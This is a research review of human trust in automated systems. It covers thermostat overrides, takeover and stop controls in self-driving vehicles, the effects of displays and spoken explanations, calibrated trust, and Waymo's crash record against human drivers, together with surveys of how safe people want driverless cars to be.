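People may override an automated system for reasons other than distrust. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports on a trial with 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered to take part. A random part of the group got a free smart thermostat, and the others kept their old one. Households with the new thermostat overrode its scheduled settings nearly 1.7 times a day on average, usually in ways that used more energy, even though no utility had imposed the schedule and they could change it whenever they liked.

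As a result, the thermostats saved almost nothing. Engineers had used models to predict that they would cut electricity use by 1.3% and gas use by 4.0%. Over 18 months, electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.70%, and neither change was statistically significant. By keeping control, residents gave up the predicted savings, though they presumably thought a warmer or cooler room was worth it.

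Researchers disagree about how much of the expected power reduction is lost to overrides. In the 2019 data, the percentage lost was about the same as the override rate, or roughly 13%. *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* found a loss of 50% among 403 Californian households, and that after 160 minutes, overrides pushed electricity use above what it would have been without the programme. Event length alone cannot explain the difference, because the typical event in the 2019 data lasted longer than 160 minutes.

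Overriding is partly a habit. In the 2019 data, override rates were higher among people who often changed their thermostat anyway, as well as during hotter weather and longer events. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covers about 5,000 US households, also lists earlier overrides as a factor in later ones.

People in the simulated house most liked a system that asked permission first, but in real homes busy residents may rarely answer its requests. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) found that households whose systems cut electricity use automatically at peak times reduced it five times as much as households that had to act themselves. Smart technology made no difference when people still had to make an effort, even if they only had to use an app. A home that acts first and lets residents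 overrule it keeps them in control with much less work, but it can make a mistake before anyone can stop it.

### Whether the controls make anyone safer

In a car, being able to take over is only useful if the person does it well. The formula for the passenger's expected risk uses the share of mistakes she thinks she would catch. The real risk depends on the share she would actually catch, and on a second term that she probably forgets:

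real risk = m × (1 − c) + e

Here, e is the chance that she causes an accident by grabbing the wheel when the car was doing fine. Suppose the car makes a dangerous mistake on 1 trip in 10,000, she would catch only 30% of those mistakes, and she would cause an accident on 1 trip in 20,000. Her real risk is then 0.00007 + 0.00005 = 0.00012, which is 20% higher than the 0.0001 she would face with no controls, even though she believes the controls have made her ten times safer.

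With these numbers, the controls would help if the car made a dangerous mistake more often than about once in 6,000 trips, because she would then prevent more accidents than she caused. The safety case for a steering wheel gets weaker as the software improves, but people's wish to have one may not weaken at the same rate.

*EMMI* (2022), a paper on building trust in automated driving, argues that occupants who are not following the traffic will find it hard to take over and may endanger road safety when they do. Shan Bao, a researcher at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, told the university's magazine that some manufacturers were thinking of skipping Level 3 because a driver who has not paid attention for a long time may not react quickly enough. UM-Dearborn points out that people may then trust Level 3 cars the most, even though manufacturers are reluctant to sell them.

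*EMMI* cites research in which people trusted an automated system more if they could overrule it, even if they never did. An unused control, such as a steering wheel, doesn't change how the car drives. The extra trust might therefore bring passengers who were too nervous closer to the level of trust the car's driving justifies, but it would make matters worse for those who already trusted the car too much.

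A stop button requires less of passengers than a steering wheel does, but people still disagree about having one in a shared vehicle. In the Berlin focus groups, one woman asked whether passengers could stop the bus if a cat ran into the road. She was relieved to hear that they could and said she would look for the button first, though she would have tried the bus without one. Another woman had been happy to ride until she heard about the button. She worried that anyone on board could press it on a whim, and said that in that case she would not ride.

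Studies of shuttles on real streets suggest that riders value some way of stopping them. In *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, 119 people rode in a shuttle in Berlin with a "hidden steward" on board. They associated their feeling of safety with the emergency button, but also with the low speed and how well the shuttle detected objects, so the study does not show how much the button contributed. *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform* describes another trial, in which headset recordings of riders' brain activity showed no raised stress, but riders still said they preferred to have an operator on board.

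None of these trials offered the same ride with and without the controls. The Dearborn experiment came closest, but its controls were hypothetical. A review quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* found that people were more willing to accept automated vehicles with a manual option than ones without a steering wheel, but it drew on studies from 2013 to 2019, when hardly anyone had ridden in either kind.

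*EMMI* proposes a compromise in which the car does the driving but takes its occupants' wishes into account. A passenger might ask it to go more slowly or leave a bigger gap, for example, but could not make it crash. That would give people a say in how the car behaves while keeping e close to zero.

Some passengers may not want a steering wheel. CCS Insight's *Trust Me, I'm a Car* describes an experiment in which people rode in a self-driving car that still had one. They found it spooky to watch the wheel turn by itself and asked whether the car needed it.

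## What transparency does to trust

Passengers who cannot steer or stop a car may still want to know what it is doing. Carmakers can tell them through a screen or a voice, and many researchers hope this will increase trust. In experiments, giving people some information sometimes raised trust a little, but giving them more added hardly anything. Wrong information lowered trust sharply, even when the car drove well.

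People use "transparency" to mean three things. One is a display of what the car senses and intends, such as a screen that outlines a cyclist and draws the car's planned path. Another is an explanation of why the car acted, such as a voice announcing that it is braking for a pedestrian. The third is disclosure by the company about what it does with passengers' data and who pays after a crash, which the maker of a car with an excellent screen may not provide.

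### Showing what the car senses and intends

In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied how drivers respond to the information on a car's display. They began with a small workshop in which people designed the display themselves. Some wanted a sparse display, like a satnav, that would alert them only in an emergency. Others wanted to see at any moment what the car was detecting and how it chose its actions.

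The researchers then recruited 206 licensed drivers online and randomly assigned each to one of the two designs. Everyone went through two stories told in computer-generated pictures. In one, another car cuts in dangerously on a busy highway. In the other, the automated car slows to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school comes into view from behind some trees. At three points in each story, participants chose what they would do, from checking their phone to taking over the driving.

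The display did not significantly change how much of the driving people left to the car (p = 0.326 on the highway and 0.593 in the suburb). The difference between the two roads was much larger and highly significant.

The overall result may hide two opposite effects. When the other car cut in, 34% of the people who had been leaving the driving to the car took over if they had the full display, compared with 20% of those with the sparse one. Among people who were already watchful, 33% took over with the full display and 52% with the sparse one. More information may have alarmed relaxed drivers and reassured nervous ones, but either difference could be due to chance. The published percentages imply that 39 of the 102 people with the full display were driving the car themselves at the time of the cut-in, as were 37 of the 104 with the sparse one.

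In *I don't like things where I do not have control*, a preliminary report on the same participants, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) wrote that the amount of information on the display influenced trust, but they reported no test of this. Trust was steadier than behaviour. People's trust ratings in the two stories correlated at 0.58, while the amount of driving they left to the car in one story was uncorrelated with the amount in the other (−0.002). People seem to arrive with much of their trust already formed and to decide how much driving to hand over based on the situation.

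Other experiments found a modest gain in trust. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), drivers' average trust score for the car was 27.8 with no information about the situation, 30.6 with some and 31.3 with more, so four-fifths of the gain came from the first increase in information. Their behaviour did not follow the same pattern. For example, the group with the most information did not differ from the group with none in how long they stayed in their lane before moving out.

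Trust also depends on what information the car shows. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which showing the car's planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users made the display more mentally demanding. Highlighting objects the car had recognised made people more aware of the traffic but did not change their trust. Planned paths may raise trust because passengers can check them within seconds by seeing where the car goes, whereas highlighting a pedestrian only shows them what they can already see through the windscreen.

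Even with a good display, trust also depends on how the car drives. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) had 239 Americans watch a recording of a simulated Level 2 car driving through ten intersections. Participants pressed the space bar when they would have taken over and rated their trust after each intersection. The car either stopped smoothly, starting to brake more than 60 metres before the line, or stopped badly, braking hard within the last 25 metres. The researchers varied the share of smooth driving (100%, 80% or 60%), the weather, and whether the screen marked detected objects and their predicted paths.

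Trust rose gradually while the car drove smoothly, fell sharply after a bad stop and then recovered more slowly than it had first grown. The researchers grouped the 138 people who had experienced comparable events by how their trust changed. The 102 "confident" participants started with more trust and lost it more slowly than the 36 "skeptical" ones.

The experiment was well set up to show what the markings on the screen did to trust, because its eight drives formed four pairs with the same weather and reliability, one drive with the markings and one without. However, Liu and colleagues did not report that comparison. Transparency does appear in their model of how trust changes from one intersection to the next, which has this general form:

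next trust = a × current trust + b₁ × visibility + b₂ × transparency + b₃ × pedestrians + b₄ × braking

The researchers published the accuracy of the model's predictions but not b₂, which would show how much the markings raised or lowered trust. Fitting the model separately to confident and skeptical people cut its prediction error by 31%, while separating people by age, gender or driving style hardly helped. One display may not suit both confident and skeptical people if they respond so differently to the same braking.

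### Explaining why the car acted

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied a car's explanations separately from its driving. They showed 232 Americans short videos of a simulated car that always drove correctly and lawfully. Each participant saw nine situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and watched each one three times with a different explanation each time. The car spoke each explanation aloud and displayed it on the dashboard.

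One version gave the correct explanation, "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, naming a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The last gave the wrong action and the wrong reason, so participants heard that the car was merging right for a cyclist while they watched it brake for a pedestrian. The first three rows of the table show average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

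| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking over | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People disliked wrong explanations and also lost confidence in the driving, even though it was identical in all three versions. Naming a cyclist instead of a pedestrian alone caused nearly two-thirds of the total drop. When both the action and the reason were wrong, confidence was another 0.45 points lower if the announced action would have caused an accident.

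The loss of confidence that Kaufman and colleagues call surprising may be reasonable. A car that announces a cyclist when it has met a pedestrian may have misread the road, and a similar mistake could matter next time. A wrong explanation is much stronger evidence of a driving problem if the same software produces both the explanations and the driving decisions than if a separate program writes the explanations, and passengers cannot tell which kind of system their car uses.

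The experiment did not include a version without explanations, so it shows that wrong explanations do harm but cannot show whether correct ones help. Even with correct explanations, most people preferred to take control. The participants were 24 years old on average and 74% were women, so the ratings do not represent Americans in general. Watching the same scene three times may also have made the mistakes stand out more than they would on a real trip.

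A second experiment tested what happens when an explanation reveals a harmless mistake. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset for three rides of about four minutes each. The car drove safely on every ride, and a voice described the car's surroundings and explained its actions.

On one ride, the explanations were vague. Every car, van and bicycle was a "vehicle", pedestrians were "road users", and the voice mentioned traffic lights without giving their colour. On the other two, the explanations were detailed enough to expose mistakes such as taking a pedestrian for a cyclist. One of 22 explanations was wrong on the first detailed ride, and 12 of 24 were wrong on the second. Participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

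| | Vague | Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wanted to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

When half the explanations were wrong, people were significantly more anxious than on either of the other rides. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking the car's decisions.

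How safe people felt depended on how many mistakes the detailed explanations exposed, while detail in itself had little effect. Vague explanations scored only 0.04 points below detailed ones with few mistakes, and the difference was not significant. These averages do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations made people feel less safe.

For some passengers, spoken explanations are the only practical kind. Blind and low-vision people interviewed for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) described trusting strangers with their lives as a normal part of getting around. "We hand over trust to somebody else every day," one of them said. For some, this made a driverless car easier to trust than it might be for a sighted person. But the interviews suggest that they would need timely explanations and consistent behaviour from the car to keep trusting it. A wrong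 announcement could be worse for these passengers because they cannot check it by looking out of the window.

*Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Ayoub, Yang and Zhou, 2020) examined teaching people about the technology in general, which is different from explaining a particular manoeuvre. The words "predictability and explainability" in its full title describe the researchers' statistical model, not a car that explains itself.

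A model trained on answers from 1,054 Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted from each person's other answers whether that person trusted automated vehicles. It was right 85.5% of the time, whereas guessing "trusts them" every time would have been right 59% of the time. Perceived benefit improved the predictions most, followed by perceived risk. People who rated their own knowledge of the cars higher also tended to trust them more, with a correlation of 0.41, but enthusiasts may just think they know more.

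Measured knowledge seems to have much less effect. The market-research company J.D. Power (2026) surveyed 2,898 US vehicle owners for an index of confidence in automated driving. Pavlov (2026), in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, reports that 58% correctly defined full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, while confidence stayed flat. The knowledge may still have changed individuals' confidence. Some people may have learned that the cars can do more than they thought, and others that their own car can do less, which would leave the average unchanged.

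### Warning people before something goes wrong

Trust also changes during a ride, and information given in advance can make any drops smaller. In two German driving-simulator experiments published in 2019, participants repeatedly rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7.

In the first study, 31 people with an average age of 24 played Tetris while riding along a motorway in a simulated Level 3 car. At one point the car issued a takeover request, a signal for the driver to take the wheel because the system has reached its limits. Average trust fell from 5.52 to 5.28, then returned to 5.52 after the car had been driving itself again for a while.

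Trust fell from 5.86 to 5.47 and then to 5.27, and it did not recover after a second takeover request near the end of the drive. The researchers measured trust only once after that request, with a slightly longer questionnaire, so the experiment cannot show whether the loss lasted.

About half of the participants also experienced a malfunction, in which the car suddenly slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 and then recovered to 5.74 as the car drove on without trouble. By the end of the main drive, they trusted the car about as much as people who had seen no malfunction.

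The second experiment tested whether a warning could prevent the fall in trust. Before the drive, some of its 47 participants learned that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. They also went through such a stop in a practice run. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

After the malfunction, trust fell by 0.47 points among people who had not received the warning (from 5.60 to 5.13) and by 0.08 points among those who had (from 5.75 to 5.67). Hearing about the car's weaknesses beforehand did not significantly lower people's initial trust.

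These results come from groups of only 11 and 12 people. The researchers found a significant dip in trust in one group and none in the other, but they did not directly test whether the change in trust differed between the groups. The warning also came with a rehearsal, which may have had more effect than the explanation. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so a malfunction on a real motorway might damage trust more.

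### Trust that matches the system

Many of these experiments treat more trust as a success, but whether it is one depends on how good the car is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Level 2 car makes a dangerous mistake on 1 trip in 1,000 and a wary driver catches 95% of these mistakes, so she misses one on 1 trip in 20,000. If a new display makes her more relaxed and she catches only 70%, she misses one on about 1 trip in 3,300, six times as often, even though the driving software hasn't changed.

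If the car made a dangerous mistake on only 1 trip in a million, the same lapse in attention would raise the rate of uncaught mistakes from 1 trip in 20 million to about 1 in 3.3 million. That is also a sixfold increase, but she would probably never experience an uncaught mistake. Raising trust is therefore dangerous in the first car but nearly harmless in this one.

Researchers aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the car is, rather than the highest possible trust. A display that calibrates trust should raise it when the car is reliable and lower it when the car is unreliable. Experiments can test this by putting the same display in a reliable car and an unreliable one and comparing how much people trust each.

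By that test, the detailed explanations in Omeiza and colleagues' simulator worked. Passengers felt 1.07 points less safe when the car misidentified half of what it announced than when it made one mistake. Vague explanations would have hidden the difference. But the passengers could not take over, so their anxiety could only help them decide whether to ride again. For a driver supervising a Level 2 car, the same anxiety would be useful because it would keep her eyes on the road.

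Many people trust driving automation too much, even though most say they are afraid of self-driving cars. In AAA's January 2023 poll, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive unsupervised, and nearly one in ten drivers thought they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep, according to Automotive Fleet. No such car was on sale. Raising the average level of trust would not help drivers who already trust their cars too much.

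Brand names probably affect trust. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a US poll in which 81% agreed with a court ruling that the terms Autopilot and Full Self-Driving may be misleading. Mentioning the court in the question may have encouraged people to agree. In the same poll, 63% thought drivers using Full Self-Driving did not pay enough attention to the road.

A survey suggests a similar problem in China, though less directly. China Daily's *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap* (2026) describes an Economist Enterprise study, supported by the brake manufacturer Brembo, of 5,135 road users and 1,022 industry professionals in ten markets. In China, 94% of road users felt safe in their everyday travel. The article reports an 80-point gap between their confidence and the professionals' assessment of safety.

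The 94% figure covers everyday travel, including walking and taking the bus, so it does not measure trust in driver assistance. The professionals also judged how serious the safety problems were rather than how safe they felt, which may have widened the gap. The same Chinese respondents did care about road safety, since 85% supported stricter measures such as lower speed limits and more speed cameras.

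The professionals' answers about driver assistance are better evidence of overtrust. Across the ten markets, 30% of them named drivers' misunderstanding or misuse of these systems as the leading cause of road-safety problems, and two-thirds thought some carmakers' advertising overstated what the systems can do. From January 2027, a mandatory Chinese standard will define the limits of driver-assistance systems more clearly and call for better user training.

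### The company, the data and the bill

Passengers who like a car's screen may still distrust the company behind it. In Vetter's 2016 survey on autonomous driving, 57.4% of respondents trusted traditional carmakers to build the cars, but only 30.1% trusted IT companies such as Google or Apple, and 51.2% mistrusted them. Carmakers led even though the survey came at a bad time for the German industry, just six months after Volkswagen's diesel-emissions scandal broke.

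In Vetter's model, trust in the manufacturer had no significant direct effect on people's attitude to autonomous driving. It mattered indirectly, because people who trusted the manufacturer also tended to trust the car. If that is right, a company's good reputation helps only to the extent that it leads people to trust the software.

In an older survey by the traffic-data company INRIX, Americans instead leaned towards technology companies. According to *Tech giants most trusted to build self driving cars*, 27% trusted technology giants to build autonomous cars, 23% trusted conventional carmakers and 4% trusted ride-hailing companies. The other 46% named none of the three. Auto Service World reported that Americans also preferred technology companies to look after their cars' data, while more British drivers trusted carmakers with it.

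More recent polls ask about brands instead. In a 2022 poll covered by CleanTechnica's *Poll Finds Tesla Most Trusted To Develop Autonomous Cars* (2022), Tesla came first among 56 brands consumers trusted to develop safe and reliable autonomous vehicles. The pollsters also asked which brands people trusted least, so a famous brand could rank high on both lists. In the later poll that hi-tech.ua describes, 72% said Tesla's robotaxi service reduced their trust in the company. Neither poll updates Vetter's figures, and his division between carmakers and IT companies no longer fits the market well, because Tesla makes both the car and the software while Waymo installs its software in cars that other companies build.

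Researchers have studied disclosure of data use much less than they have studied displays. In Vetter's driving survey, 66.5% of respondents worried that their personal data would not be secure. This concern had the second-largest weight (0.344) of the six disadvantages he listed, after the loss of driving pleasure (0.569). In his survey on letting an energy supplier control household appliances remotely, data use had almost no weight.

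In the 2019 survey of 129 Germans, however, people who guarded their privacy trusted the smart home less. That home had cameras, while the energy supplier's system only switched appliances. Worry about data may depend more on what images or sound a device can capture than on whether it is in a house or on the road.

Smart-home companies do not always tell owners important things, such as that a device has lost software support. If a carmaker failed to tell owners this, the result could be worse than inconvenience, because neglected software is more serious in a car than in a speaker.

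None of these surveys tested whether telling people more about a company's conduct would make them trust it more, and it could easily make them trust it less. The Dearborn experiment suggests that a company that disclosed a hurried launch might lose passengers, and they might be right to stay away.

Liability was the most widespread concern in Vetter's driving survey. Some 85.3% agreed that it was unclear who would be accountable for an accident, and 69.3% chose the strongest form of agreement. Yet this concern had the smallest weight of the six disadvantages (0.122). A worry that nearly everyone shares cannot explain why some people are keener on the cars than others, even if it makes everyone a little less keen. Clear rules on who pays could therefore matter more than the weight suggests, but this survey cannot show how much.

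## Safety records, crashes and first-hand experience

Over millions of trips, the robotaxis with the best-documented record crash much less often than human drivers, yet few people think driverless cars are safer. In experiments, people wanted the cars to be several times as safe as human drivers. Fear rose after the fatal crashes of 2018 but not after a notorious crash in 2023. People who have ridden in driverless cars like them more than other people do, but many of these riders probably liked the idea beforehand.

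### Waymo's crash record

In September 2026, Waymo published figures on the more than 270 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June. It estimated that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo's cars and about 1,026 (841 / 0.82) for human drivers.

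The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Automated and human drivers are hard to compare because companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the regulator, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the companies' reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police, along with doubtful cases. This left 159 of 736 crashes. Waymo cars with no human driver on board had 64 of them, over about 50 million miles.

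The table compares those crashes with police-reported ones in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways. Rates are per million miles.

| City | All crashes, Waymo | All crashes, human drivers | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
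| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Overall, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, too few to mean much. In San Francisco they had only 35% fewer crashes, which Streetsblog (2026) suggests may be due to inconsistent police reporting. The injury figures support that explanation, because injury crashes are harder to leave unreported, and Waymo's cars had 76% fewer of them in San Francisco, close to the reductions in Phoenix (81%) and Los Angeles (77%).

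Waymo and IIHS both find that Waymo's cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although the two count crashes differently. Waymo's figures imply about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.8 for human drivers, both roughly two and a half times the IIHS rates. The IIHS researchers usually left out cases in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene, while Waymo's researchers added estimates of the crashes that human drivers never report. It is reassuring that both methods give nearly the same percentage.

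Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to recent cars with driver assistance.

Driverless cars also crash in different ways from human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types for all US operators. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind.

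### Objections to the record

Almost all of the safety record comes from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Jang's method works without mileage, but it therefore can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers. People who trust Waymo because of these figures have no comparable reason to trust other companies' robotaxis.

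Many of Waymo's cars were also empty when they crashed, so they had no passengers to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, their figure rose to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Exposing fewer people to harm benefits a city, but a passenger wants to know the risk when she is in the car.

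In some respects, the cars also drive in easier conditions than people do. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that Waymo operates only on city roads it has mapped in advance. Teoh and colleagues excluded motorways from the human figures, but they could not match the remaining roads to those Waymo uses. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. However, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

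Another objection is that the standard set by human drivers is, in the words of a Streetsblog headline, "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a car safe, since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober, careful driver would gain less by switching to a robotaxi than the 68% suggests.

Operators also write the crash reports themselves. Jang used a language model to sort the reports by type, and tested it on 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to how the companies described the crashes, and therefore relied on the contact data for the rear-end result.

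The IIHS data don't yet show much about deaths. At the human rate of 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles, with about a one-in-three chance of having none. The absence of deaths in Waymo's reports for those years is therefore weak evidence that its cars have a lower fatal crash rate. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the newer total of 270 million miles, but Waymo's summary doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries.

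### How safe people want the cars to be

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked Americans how safe a driverless car would have to be before they would ride in it. In the first study, 1,745 people from a nationally representative YouGov panel answered on a slider from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

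The researchers also asked respondents what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car, and self-rating predicted how safe they wanted the car to be better than age or gender did.

That 66% is close to Waymo's 68%, so a typical respondent who accepted the IIHS finding would conclude that the robotaxi drives about as safely as they do. Most respondents must be overestimating their own safety, since the average driver cannot have two-thirds fewer accidents than average. But passengers decide whether to ride based on their own estimates, so a car that is far safer than average can still seem no safer to them than driving themselves.

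People also held machines to a higher standard. In the third study, 1,925 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the share of American drivers that a taxi driver or self-driving car would have to be safer than. On average, they wanted the taxi driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and the self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

The same study tried to lower these demands by teaching half the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their self-ratings from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but not of self-driving cars. If overconfidence caused the high demands on the cars, correcting it should have reduced them, so the link between the two may have another cause.

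Men's answers in AAA's polls also don't fit the overconfidence theory well. Korosec (2018) reports in *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars* that 73% of US drivers rated themselves better than average, including about eight in ten men. Yet men were less afraid than women to ride in a self-driving car (52% compared with 73%). Men's comfort with technology or risk may outweigh any effect of their higher opinion of their driving.

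### Four to five times as safe

Asking people to name a number encourages them to pick a high one. Liu, Wang and Vincent used a less direct method in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Participants in South Korea and China read about risks such as one death a year for every 10,000 people and said how acceptable each was. One group judged the risks of human-driven vehicles and the other those of self-driving ones. For each group, the researchers plotted how the share of people who accepted a risk fell as the risk became more frequent.

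The horizontal distance between the curves shows how much safer people wanted self-driving vehicles to be than human-driven ones. Half of the Koreans accepted about 10 deaths per million people a year from human-driven vehicles but only 2.2 from self-driving ones, so they wanted self-driving vehicles to be about 4.5 times as safe (10 / 2.2). The researchers averaged these ratios over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%. The table compares the results with the IIHS figures for Waymo, which are human drivers' crash rates divided by Waymo's.

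| Kind of crash | Times as safe, wanted in South Korea | Times as safe, wanted in China | Times as safe, Waymo in 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 | too few miles to tell |

Waymo does better on injuries than these participants demanded, partly because some of its cars are empty, and falls a little short on minor crashes. Americans might set different standards. The Chinese results also don't independently confirm the figure of four to five times, because they come from the 499-person survey that Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) used to introduce the method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*

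According to Insurance Journal (2018), that earlier study considered the risk only tolerable if the cars were four to five times as safe. To be broadly acceptable, the risk would have to fall a hundredfold, to about the level of trains and airliners.

People demand much more safety in questionnaires than they do in life. South Korea's road death rate was about 85 per million people a year, more than eight times the rate that half of the Koreans in the survey accepted from human drivers, yet Koreans kept driving. They may be as flexible about self-driving cars once the cars are useful to them. Shariff and colleagues make a similar point about their own studies, which asked about cars that hardly anyone could use.

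### Whether people know the record, and whether it would help

Only 7% of Americans told YouGov in May 2026 that a driverless car was currently the safer ride, which suggests that few know or believe the safety record. But the question was about driverless cars in general, and people may reasonably doubt companies that don't publish their mileage.

Direct tests of whether the crash figures change people's minds are hard to find. The closest is the second study by Liu, Wang and Vincent, in which 292 students at a Chinese university imagined taking a taxi. Some read that the taxi had a human driver of average safety, and others that it was a self-driving car as safe as the average human driver. The students trusted the self-driving car less and feared it more. Their lower trust explained why they found its risks less acceptable, but their greater fear did not.

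Students who fully believed the description had no reason to trust the car's driving less. Those who did trust it less may have doubted the claim, or thought that an average could hide strange and unpredictable mistakes. Because every student received a safety claim, the study cannot show whether the claim raised trust, only that it did not eliminate the gap in trust.

Shariff and colleagues think that advertising safety could even do harm. They cite research on "betrayal aversion", people's tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes injury. In one experiment, people awarded larger damages to fire victims when a smoke alarm had caused the fire than when a refrigerator had. A robotaxi company that sells itself on safety might likewise face a stronger backlash after a fatal crash than one that sells itself on convenience. This is an argument by analogy, and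 none of their three studies tested it.

Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate from the research organisation RAND that allowing automated cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Saving those lives depends on people being willing to use the cars, which these surveys put in doubt.

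### What crashes do to opinion

*Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff et al., 2017) named overreaction to accidents as one of three obstacles to adoption. In October 2017, 63% of US drivers told AAA they were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla driver died days later with Autopilot on. In AAA's April survey, the share of drivers who were afraid had risen to 73%.

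AAA interviewed 1,004 adults for the first poll. If the second poll was about as large, the ten-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The timing of the rise also strongly suggests that the crashes caused it.

However, Korosec reports that fear was even higher before the crashes, at 78% in early 2017. It fell 15 points by the autumn, with the biggest drop among millennials, from 73% to 49%. AAA's figure therefore fell more in a few months before the crashes than it rose after two deaths, and some of the rise to 73% may have been a return from an unusually low reading. Fear was still at 71% in the spring of 2019, so if the crashes caused the rise, the effect lasted at least a year.

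The polls since 2023 show no such reaction. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month. Teoh and colleagues name this crash and Uber's as the two that reduced public confidence. But AAA's measure of fear was 68% in January 2023, before the crash, and 66% in its 2024 poll. The biggest recent rise came earlier, between the 2022 and 2023 polls.

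An annual poll can miss a reaction that fades within weeks, and it cannot show what would have happened without the crash, such as whether fear might have fallen faster. Polling the same people shortly before and after a crash would give better evidence, but pollsters cannot know when to run the first poll. They could question the same panel every month, as some political pollsters do, so that they have recent answers when a crash happens.

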